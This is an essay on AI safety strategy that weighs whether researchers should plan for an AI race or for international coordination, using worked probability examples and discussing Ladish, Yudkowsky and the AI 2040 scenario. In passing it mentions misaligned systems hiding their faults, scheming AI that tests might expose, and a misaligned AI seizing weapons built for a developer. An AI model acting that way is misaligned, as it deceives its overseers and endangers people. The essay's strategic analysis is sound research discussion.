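The probability of coordination is still 15%. But a warning came first in 80% of the coordinated cases (12 of the 15 percentage points), compared with about a third of the races. So a researcher planning for an agreement should usually assume that a real failure has already alarmed governments, drawn public attention and brought new money for safety, and that researchers can study it.

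That reduces the value of some work under an agreement. Suppose Analyst 2's project would only demonstrate a danger that a warning would also reveal. Regulators would then learn something new from it in just 20% of coordinated cases, and the value she expects from the coordinated world would fall from 0.00375 to 0.00075. A method for fixing the danger wouldn't lose value this way, and governments might want it more urgently after a warning.

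Evidence gathered now can be worth much more for bringing about an agreement. Suppose a team has a 10% chance of producing evidence as convincing as a clear warning. In the 40% of cases where a warning comes anyway, this evidence doesn't change the chance of coordination. In the other 60%, the evidence raises that chance from 5% to 30%. The project adds 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.015 to the probability of coordination, which is worth 0.009 to Analyst 1 and about 0.0074 to Analyst 2. Analyst 1 expects more than twice as much value from his original research project, while Analyst 2 expects considerably less from hers.

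Laboratory evidence may not frighten governments as much as a real disaster. If it raised the chance of coordination only half as much, both values would halve. The calculation also assumes that warnings cause agreements. If governments that are good at noticing warnings are also good at reaching agreements for other reasons, giving a less capable government a warning will achieve less than the table shows.

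Researchers can also make it more likely that a real incident counts as a warning. In early August, Kokotajlo complained that OpenAI was releasing few details about the Hugging Face incident. People who can't see what happened can easily dismiss an incident as a fault in one company's test. In the example, if better investigation and disclosure raised the chance of a clear warning from 40% to 50%, the probability of coordination would rise by 2.5 points. Kokotajlo's own revision, from 15% to 18%, was about this size, and corresponds to the chance of a clear warning rising from 40% to 52%. If he had thought the incident was already a clear warning, his estimate would have risen to 30% under the same assumptions.

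The benefit of better verification tools also depends on warnings. In the earlier model, better tools raised the probability of coordination by a fifth, from 15% to 18%. If they raise it by a fifth whether or not there is a warning, the probability goes from 30% to 36% with a warning and from 5% to 6% without one. Cases where a warning comes first then account for 2.4 of the three added percentage points. Engineers who start building the tools only after the warning may miss most of the benefit, because governments could lose interest before the tools are ready.

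### Slower progress and harder alignment

Slower AI progress might also make coordination more likely, because governments would have more time to notice the problem, negotiate and develop inspection methods. Harder alignment might do the same by causing more visible failures. The next table adds two invented examples to the warning example. In each, the fact has a 50% chance of being true, and coordination still has a 15% chance overall.

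| Fact | Coordination if true | Coordination if false | How often true in a race | How often true under coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear warning | 30% | 5% | 33% | 80% |
| Slower progress | 22% | 8% | 46% | 73% |
| Harder alignment | 20% | 10% | 47% | 67% |

These links can make an agreement look more or less useful than it is. Suppose the chance of success in a race is 40% if progress is slow and 20% if it is fast, and an agreement adds 30 percentage points in either case. The average chance of success is about 65% under coordination and 29% in a race, a difference of more than 35 points. About five of those points come from the slower progress that tends to accompany an agreement, so a campaigner who brought about a deal without changing the pace of progress beforehand would raise the chance of success by only 30 points.

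Harder alignment has the opposite effect. Suppose the chance of success in a race is 50% if alignment is easy and 10% if it is hard, and an agreement adds 40 points in either case. The average chance of success is then about 63% under coordination and 31% in a race. The 32-point difference understates the agreement's value by a fifth, because governments are more likely to reach an agreement when alignment is hard.

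Faster progress or harder alignment could make coordination either more or less likely. Rapid progress could frighten governments into acting, while slow progress might let them put off a decision year after year. If alignment is hard because misaligned systems hide their faults, the most dangerous situation would produce few warnings, and governments might see no reason to agree. Analysts who make the same forecast about coordination can therefore expect very different coordinated worlds, depending on whether they think dangerous AI will fail visibly.

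If governments agree to slow down because of visible AI failures, safety researchers will probably face a hard alignment problem and have many examples to learn from. They will need methods that work when alignment is hard, even if those methods are slow and expensive. If failures stay hidden, a race is more likely and researchers will have fewer examples, so tests that can expose a scheming system become more valuable before any agreement exists.

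## How analysts choose which world to plan for

Few people who choose safety work calculate every term of the formula. Most follow a simpler rule, and two people with the same forecast can choose different projects because their rules differ. Five rules are common: plan for the most probable world, play to your outs, maximise log-odds, work towards the best world within reach, and cover as many worlds as possible. The two analysts are a useful test of each rule because they agree that coordination has a 15% chance and disagree only about the chances of success.

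### Plan for the most probable world

The simplest rule is to prepare for the most likely future. Both analysts think a race is nearly six times as likely as coordination, so under this rule both would work on methods for a race. That suits Analyst 1, who expects 93% of his research's value to come from the race world, but it suits Analyst 2 badly. If she has to choose between a project that works only in a race and an equally good one that works only under an agreement, following the rule means giving up more than three-quarters of the value she could have had.

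The rule leaves out how much difference the work makes in each world. With probabilities of 0.85 and 0.15, it gives the right answer unless the work does more than about 5.7 times (0.85 / 0.15) as much good in the less likely world. Analyst 2 thinks the work does 25 times as much good there, so by that estimate the rule gives the wrong answer.

The answer also depends on how the planner divides up the future. If Analyst 1 splits the race world into six equally likely kinds of race, each has a 14% chance, and coordination becomes the most probable single world, even though the overall chance of a race hasn't changed. Some of *AI 2040*'s authors give the open race only a 25% chance, so even a planner who thinks it is the most likely outcome could be preparing for something that probably won't happen.

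Defenders of the rule can point out that the rule needs only one kind of estimate. Analyst 2's conclusion depends on a 1% estimate that nobody can check. A planner who distrusts such figures may do better to prepare for what is likely than to guess where effort matters most.

Greenblatt comes close to this rule when he recommends concentrating on Plans C and D, the careful leader and the small team inside a careless company. But he considers the risk of takeover under each plan as well as the plan's probability. On his estimates of that risk, research that adds 0.1 to the log-odds of success would raise the chance of success by about 0.7 percentage points under Plan A, where success is already likely, and by about 1.9 points under Plan E, where hardly anyone makes an effort. The gain under Plan E depends on somebody using the research, and because nobody may, he recommends building political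 will in that case instead.

### Play to your outs

In April 2022, the AI safety researcher Jeffrey Ladish borrowed a rule from the card game *Magic: The Gathering* in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. A player who is far behind and tries to limit the damage usually just loses more slowly. A good player instead works out which cards could still win the game, called "outs", and prepares for one of them to turn up, even if it probably won't.

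For someone choosing safety work, this means planning for the worlds where effort could change the outcome, which are those near even odds on the success curve. Analyst 1 finds more of these worlds in a race, where S(1 − S) is 0.21, than under coordination, where it is 0.09. Analyst 2 finds almost none in a race (0.0099) and many under coordination (0.25). Analyst 1 therefore plans for a race and Analyst 2 plans for coordination, as the formula also implies.

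The rule goes wrong if the planner forgets how unlikely the out is. Suppose Analyst 2 cuts her estimate of the chance of coordination from 15% to 3%. Her research would still do the most good if there were an agreement, but she should now work on the race, because she values that work at 0.00096, compared with 0.00075 for work that depends on an agreement.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's scenario applies the rule to politics. The commenter thinks there is too little political will today for the restrictions on AI research that would help most, but that a surge of political will is one of the likelier ways for humanity to get lucky. The commenter would therefore put most effort into having a good enough plan ready for that surge.

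Readers replying to *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* repeatedly point out that people planning for AI, unlike card players, don't know what is in their deck. Joe Collman warns planners not to assume that an apparent out is real, or that the outs they have thought of are a large share of those that exist. Another reader adds that one out may be that the next few turns go better than expected, in which case ordinary good play beats any special plan.

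A third reader objects that any win is better than any loss in a game, but outside a game the harm done by a plan still matters. A drastic measure that causes great hardship may be worth taking if it cuts the risk of extinction by two percentage points, but it may not be if it cuts the risk by only 0.02 points, even if nothing better is available.

Ladish accepts much of this. He doesn't want people to bet on one clever scheme, and he says playing to outs may mean spending most of one's time looking for them. That could involve searching for new alignment strategies, finding exceptionally talented researchers, or working on policies that give researchers more time. He admitted he didn't know of any outs himself and was working on things an out might require. He worries more that people who can't imagine winning will stop looking. A leading alignment researcher told him that constantly hearing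 every plan would fail had hurt their motivation.

### Maximise log-odds

Ladish was replying to "Death with Dignity", an essay that MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky published on 1 April 2022. Yudkowsky presented it partly as an April Fools' joke, but Ladish notes that Yudkowsky had said nearly all of it on other days.

Yudkowsky thinks humanity will almost certainly fail to align AI. Doubling a chance of survival that rounds to 0% still leaves it rounding to 0%, so it's hard for anyone who agrees with him to stay motivated. He suggests aiming instead for "dignity", which he measures in the log-odds of survival. At such low odds, every doubling of the chance adds the same amount of dignity.

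Yudkowsky gives the example of a researcher who studies the inside of an AI system and finds signs that it may be planning to deceive its developers. The managers carry on because the evidence is uncertain and their rivals are close behind. Yudkowsky still thinks humanity would fail with more dignity in that world than in one where nobody had looked.

Playing to outs gives extra weight to worlds near even odds because it uses S(1 − S) to convert gains in log-odds into gains in probability. Counting log-odds directly removes that weight, so a project with d = 0.1 is worth 0.1 in both a nearly hopeless world and an evenly balanced one. Weighting by each world's probability gives the analysts' research a value of 0.085 from the race and 0.015 from coordination. Both analysts get the same figures, because their disagreement about the chances of success no longer affects the answer.

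The table shows how much of the research's value comes from the race world under each method.

| Method | Analyst 1 | Analyst 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The full formula | 93% | 18% |
| Only the most probable world | 100% | 100% |
| Only the success curve, ignoring how likely each world is | 70% | 4% |
| Average log-odds | 85% | 85% |

Analyst 2 would also change her mind about campaigning. Under the formula she slightly preferred the campaign to the research, but raising the probability of coordination by one percentage point adds 0.046 to her average log-odds, less than half of what the research adds.

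One reader objected that maximising average log-odds leads to strange choices. Suppose humanity can have either a certain 0.5% chance of survival or a coin toss between 0.1% and 1%. The coin toss is better because it gives a 0.55% chance overall. But its average log-odds equal those of a certain 0.32% chance, so someone who maximises average log-odds would turn it down. They might even avoid finding out how bad the situation is, because splitting one middling estimate into a good one and a bad one lowers the average log-odds.

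A planner can avoid this by calculating the overall probability of success before converting it to log-odds. The planner would then choose the same projects as under the formula, because log-odds rise whenever the probability does, and Analyst 2 would go back to preparing for an agreement.

Yudkowsky replied that log-odds should guide short-term choices, while the long-term goal is to raise the probability of success. He compared the problem to gambling. A gambler with a 51% chance of doubling their money and a 49% chance of losing it all comes out ahead on average, but after staking everything ten times in a row has only about one chance in 840 of having anything left. A gambler who expects more bets should therefore stake only part of their money each time. Work at the bottom of the success curve can build up in a similar way. Doubling odds of 1 to 1,000 once barely changes the probability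 of success, but doubling them ten times makes the odds about even.

This is a good reason for people in a bad position to take small improvements seriously, but not for Analyst 2 to neglect the coordinated world, where she thinks the odds are already even. Yudkowsky himself says he worked hardest when he thought the chance of survival was around 50%, because effort matters more on the steep part of the curve. If *Success without dignity* is right that humanity isn't at the bottom of the curve, planners can judge work by how much it raises the probability of survival.

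### Comfortable improbabilities

Yudkowsky also advises people to keep living mentally in the world they think is real, however bad it looks, and this advice doesn't depend on log-odds. He is arguing against a line of thought that can easily follow from playing to outs. A researcher whose scheme will work only if alignment is easy might reason that if alignment is hard, everyone is doomed whatever the researcher does, so they may as well assume it is easy. Yudkowsky's critics and supporters call such assumptions "comfortable improbabilities".

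Yudkowsky's most practical objection is that people rarely stop at one such assumption. They meet another unwelcome fact, decide that they are doomed if it's true, and assume it away too. Suppose a planner assumes that alignment is easy, then that governments will agree in time, and then that no careless company will get ahead before then. If each assumption has an independent 30% chance of being true, the plan covers 30% of possible futures after the first, 9% after the second and 2.7% after the third. Yudkowsky says that if there were ever a good case for risking everything on an improbable assumption, people could do it only once, and that those who reason this way usually don't keep count.

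Suppose the plan would raise the chance of success by 40 percentage points if all three assumptions held. The chance that they all hold is 2.7%, so the plan's expected gain is 0.027 × 40, or about 1.1 points. A modest project that added two points in every future would be worth nearly twice as much, but a planner who forgets the 2.7% chance will compare two points with 40.

The assumptions may not be independent. If governments agree, they can probably stop a careless company from getting ahead, so the chance of the third assumption might be 80% instead of 30%. The assumptions would then all hold in 7.2% of futures, which is much better than 2.7% but still a small share. A planner who relies on such a link should be able to explain why it exists.

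Yudkowsky also thinks people overestimate their plans even within the world they have assumed. When engineers are wrong about how a rocket works, it usually explodes rather than reaching its target on half the fuel. He expects AI alignment to be at least as unforgiving, because nobody has done it before or can fully test a solution in advance. He thinks a plan that looks 40% likely to work has practically no chance, and even one he felt sure of might have only a 50% chance. He gives no data for these adjustments, and someone who has seen alignment methods work on current models could reasonably make smaller ones.

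He pictures survival differently. If humanity survives, he thinks, something will probably have gone better than anyone predicted, and people who had kept track of their real situation will have been ready to use it. Some stroke of luck is much more likely than the particular one a planner is counting on. For example, a team that had assumed alignment was easy would have little to offer if the luck turned out to be a ten-year treaty.

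One commenter on his essay imagines someone who decides early in life to build a time machine because it would be immensely valuable. The evidence against the idea mounts, but the inventor thinks the stakes are too high to give up. If they had accepted that they couldn't build one, they might have built a flying car instead.

#### When assuming a world is sound

People can plan for an unlikely world without convincing themselves that it is likely. For example, an engineer might develop tools for checking compliance with an AI treaty, even though governments had only a 30% chance of wanting one in the earlier model. The engineer can work full-time as if governments will want a treaty, because the estimated gain of three percentage points in the probability of coordination already includes that 30%. If a treaty became less likely, the engineer would value the work less.

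Greenblatt and Larsen do something similar. They plan in detail for one world, Plan C, but their roadmap also includes work that would make a move to Plan A or B more likely, according to the *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*.

Planning around an assumption becomes self-deception when the planner picks the assumption because the alternative is unpleasant, stops multiplying the plan's value by the assumption's probability, and answers every objection with "otherwise we're doomed anyway". Planners can find this hard to notice in themselves. A colleague can ask the planner to write down each assumption with its probability, and to explain what the plan would do in worlds where the assumptions are false. A planner who can't explain this has probably stopped thinking about those worlds.

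Ladish agrees that playing to outs could encourage people to rely on comfortable but improbable assumptions, and he tells them not to. But he distinguishes these assumptions from "things that have to work in order to avoid extinction". He expects any plan that could succeed to need several things to go right, and he thinks it is legitimate to work on one of them even if the others probably won't come together in time.

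How seriously an analyst should take coordination depends on how much of humanity's total chance of success they think comes from the coordinated world. For Analyst 2, that share is about 90%, so she has to take coordination seriously even though it is unlikely. For Analyst 1, it is only about 35%. If he assumed an agreement because races are depressing to think about, he would ignore most of humanity's chance of success.

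#### Damage to outs that nobody has seen

A plan for one world can do harm in the others. If the plan worth 1.1 points also lowered the chance of success by one point in the other 97.3% of futures, almost all of its value would disappear. Collman warns about harm that the planner never notices. People can act as though their plan were the last remaining hope without claiming that it is, just by forgetting to ask what else might work and whether their plan would get in its way.

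The *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* gives the example of a leading developer using its AI to design missiles and drones for attacking data centres. These weapons might help the developer's country keep its lead without a rushed race to superintelligence, but a misaligned AI could take control of them. A rival that learned about the weapons might also become less willing to negotiate, which would reduce the chance of an agreement that the weapons' designers had already given up on.

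Lying can do similar damage. Someone might exaggerate how well safety work is going to attract money or keep people calm, and justify it by saying the plan is the only hope. Yudkowsky argues that if an unexpected opportunity then appeared, people would need to coordinate quickly but would have no reason to believe anyone who had lied to them.

It is also much easier to invent a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves alignment. Collman therefore thinks the harm done by a few people who become convinced of a desperate plan could outweigh the good done by many others. Ladish considers this a legitimate concern, but adds that people drawn to rash, destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out.

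### Work towards the best world within reach

For *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project instead asked what ought to happen, chose a version it considered "plausible enough to aim for", and worked out how governments could get there. *Introducing Plan A* presents the result as a positive vision for readers who may find it hard to imagine one.

Both analysts think success is far more likely under coordination than in a race, so both would follow this rule by working toward an agreement. That suits Analyst 2, who valued an extra percentage point of coordination slightly more than her research, but not Analyst 1, who valued it far less than his. The rule is based on the difference between the two worlds and leaves out how much anyone can do to move from one to the other.

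Someone can follow the rule without expecting to succeed. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even under Plan A, a risk he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone. He recommends the plan because he thinks the alternatives are worse. Overall, he thinks "we are not going to solve these problems in time".

A reader of the scenario's announcement admired its detail but thought it took too much about politics for granted. The scenario depends on political leaders coming to see AI as a race to superintelligence and connecting it with their policy towards China, which the reader thinks most politicians see as a separate issue. The reader also couldn't find in the scenario the possibility that the US government might take over AI companies if voters became angry enough with them. A plan that sets out every step at least lets readers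 identify which step they doubt and suggest what might happen instead.

People also disagree about which reachable world is best. One contributor who spent months on the scenario called it the best plan written up in such detail, but prefers a version in which governments restrict the supply of chips much more tightly and rely less on slowing algorithmic progress. That version might delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years. Another commenter wants a delay long enough for people to become more intelligent through genetic or other enhancement. Kokotajlo thinks substantially raising the intelligence of the whole population would take at least 30 years, and probably more than 60. If the best world needs that long, a ten-year deal is only a step towards it.

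Steps towards an ideal world can make things worse if people never reach it. Under Plan A, companies publish their research because an agreement limits what anyone may do with it. If American companies published everything before there was an agreement, rivals would catch up, and the careful leader in Plan C would lose the months it needed for safety work. So anyone who works backwards from an ideal world should check whether each step is useful on its own.

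Kokotajlo's nearer-term proposals do better on this test. According to Rodriguez and Cox, they include whistleblower protections, chip tracking, and a rule that companies use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research and development. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. If an American slowdown also slowed Chinese developers, as he expects, the first step would gain some time even if China declined.

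### Cover many worlds

A planner who doubts all of these forecasts can try to prepare for several worlds at once. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* contrasts this with a depth-first plan, which follows a single path from today's AI to aligned superintelligence and fails if any step does. Its main example is the safety plan that Google published in April 2025, which it considers the best among the leading AI companies' plans. It finds at least eight conditions that have to hold:

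- AI improves fairly predictably, without large jumps.
- When new capabilities appear, there is enough time to work out safeguards.
- Somebody can tell which level of capability is dangerous.
- Tests reveal dangerous capabilities where they exist.
- The AI that helps with alignment research is itself aligned, or people can easily spot that it isn't, or they can use it safely anyway.
- Google devotes enough computing power to alignment when it could use it for something more profitable.
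- AI that is capable enough to solve alignment isn't already a threat to humanity.
- AI that falls short of superintelligence is able to solve alignment.

If each of the eight conditions had an independent 90% chance of holding, the chance that all of them held would be 43%. At 80% each, it would be 17%.

The fifth condition is the least fragile, because there are three ways to meet it. A breadth-first plan takes this approach throughout, with one action that depends on condition A, a second that works even if A is false but depends on B, and a third that depends only on C. If A, B and C each have an independent 30% chance, a plan that needs all three has a 2.7% chance of working, while a plan that needs only one has a 66% chance.

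The 66% assumes that the conditions are independent. If all three were true or false together, for example because they all depended on slow AI progress, the broad plan would have only a 30% chance. Three safety methods that all need a reliable test for scheming provide much less backup for one another than a safety method and a treaty do.

The essay recommends focusing on the paths with the fewest conditions, though it acknowledges in a note that the real aim is the highest probability that all of a path's conditions hold. A path with one condition at 20% is worse than a path with three at 70% each, which have a 34% chance of all holding. This distinction matters for the essay's reading of Barnett and Scher, whose report it calls the broadest published plan. It interprets them as preferring an Off Switch and Halt because that path has the fewest conditions and several ways of succeeding.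 But if one of those conditions is that rival governments agree to stop, that condition alone could be less likely to hold than several easier ones together.

A sceptical commenter asks what a broad plan could look like. The commenter thinks nothing will help if AI can go from harmless to far beyond human ability in one short training run, with no warning. Otherwise, in the commenter's view, every plan depends on people building a chain of AI systems in which each one reliably aligns the next. This is a good objection to plans that are only superficially varied. But an agreed halt wouldn't depend on the chain while it lasted, and Google's plan already has some breadth. Google tries first to make its AI pursue the right goals, and then to limit the harm the AI could do if that fails.

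Planning in detail for every possibility would never end, so the essay gives priority to the first few branches, where most of the probability is. A planner should prepare for both a race and an agreement before preparing for five kinds of race. The essay also recommends that governments require AI companies to plan for each of a list of scenarios, including different speeds of AI progress.

If each of the two analysts split their effort evenly between a project for a race and one for an agreement, Analyst 1 would lose about 46% of the value he could get by specialising, and Analyst 2 would lose about 39%. These losses assume that their estimates are right and that returns don't diminish. If Analyst 2 is right, an even split would still be worth nearly three times as much as putting everything into the race project.

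Projects that work in both worlds avoid most of this loss. The original research project, with d = 0.1 in either world, is worth more to each analyst than an equally effective project that works in only one. Analyst 1 should switch to a project that works only in a race if it is at least 8% more effective in that world. Analyst 2 should switch to a project that works only under an agreement if it is at least 22% more effective in that world.

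Measures that take little effort and don't interfere with anything else are also good candidates. One reader suggests writing stories in which AI systems behave well, in the hope that models trained on them will behave better. The reader doubts this would have much effect, but several such measures together might achieve something.

### Acting for similar people in other worlds

Some people have a stranger reason for planning for a world that may not be their own. They imagine other worlds, or other ways this one might have gone, in which people have the same evidence as Analyst 2 and reason as she does. Safety work decides the outcome in some of these worlds, while in others humanity is doomed or safe whatever anyone does. If she gives up because her own world is probably lost, her counterparts will give up too, including those who could have succeeded. On this view, she should choose what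 she would want all of them to do.

One alignment researcher uses a similar argument against assuming that alignment is easy. If everyone who thinks alignment is probably hard works only on the easy version, nobody will have worked on the hard version in the worlds where it is needed. The researcher wants people to cooperate with their counterparts by continuing with whatever looks promising on the evidence. The researcher also thinks the hard case is likely enough, and their plan for it workable enough, to be worth the effort.

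Ordinary expected value may be reason enough to plan for worlds where the outcome is still open. Imagine 100 worlds that look identical to the people in them. In 90 the outcome is settled, and in the other ten a researcher's work raises the chance of success by one percentage point. If the researcher in every world does the work, the average gain is 0.1 points. A researcher who considers only their own world, and thinks there is a 10% chance that its outcome is still open, also expects a gain of 0.1 points. Adding the benefit to counterparts in the other worlds would count the same gain twice.

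The argument makes a difference only if the researcher learns that the outcome in this world is settled. Continuing would then help nobody here, and the researcher could save lives by paying for malaria nets instead. The researcher's counterparts in undecided worlds haven't learned that, so they face a different decision, and it isn't clear why one decision should affect the other. A defender of the argument could reply that the researcher should stick to the policy they would have chosen before learning the truth. Philosophers disagree about whether that is rational, but people choosing safety work today don't have to resolve the question, because nobody knows that the outcome is settled.

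Researchers' decisions help determine the outcome. A sceptic might object that facts about computers and governments could already determine it, even if nobody knows which way, but that alone is no reason for researchers to stop trying to influence it.

### Dividing the work

Most people can't prepare for every world. Their skills often suit only one, and someone who divides each week between five projects may finish none of them. The field can still cover many worlds if each person prepares for only one.

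Suppose a field of 100 researchers gives each analyst an even chance of being right. If we average the analysts' estimates, about 79% of the value of research comes from the race and 21% from coordination. The race gets the larger share because Analyst 1 expects research to achieve much more overall. If returns diminish according to the doubling rule, the field should have about 79 people preparing for a race and 21 preparing for an agreement. If it instead has 90 preparing for a race and 10 for an agreement, one more person preparing for an agreement adds about two and a half times as much as one more preparing for a race. In that case, even Analyst 1 could have good reason to fund work on an agreement, provided he takes Analyst 2's view seriously.

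Which world a person should plan for depends on what others are already doing, which people often don't know. If 30 researchers noticed the same shortage and moved at once, they would create a shortage in the work they left. Funders can reduce this problem by publishing what they support and filling gaps gradually. People with skills that are useful in only one world should usually stay where they are and let more flexible colleagues move.

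Specialists can also undermine one another. A commenter on Ladish's post doubts that playing to outs would work for 100 people without shared leadership, and imagines them doing "a bunch of random stuff that is often at cross-purposes". For example, a race specialist might tell ministers that a new method makes a treaty unnecessary, or a campaigner for a halt might persuade good researchers to leave alignment. Specialists don't have to do each other's jobs, but they do need to find out what the others are relying on and avoid damaging it.

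With that condition, specialising in an unlikely world isn't a comfortable improbability. Analyst 2 can devote her career to research for an agreement she thinks is 15% likely, because other people are preparing for the other 85%. She should still report the 15% estimate when a funder or a government asks what to expect, because they need it to decide how many people should join her.
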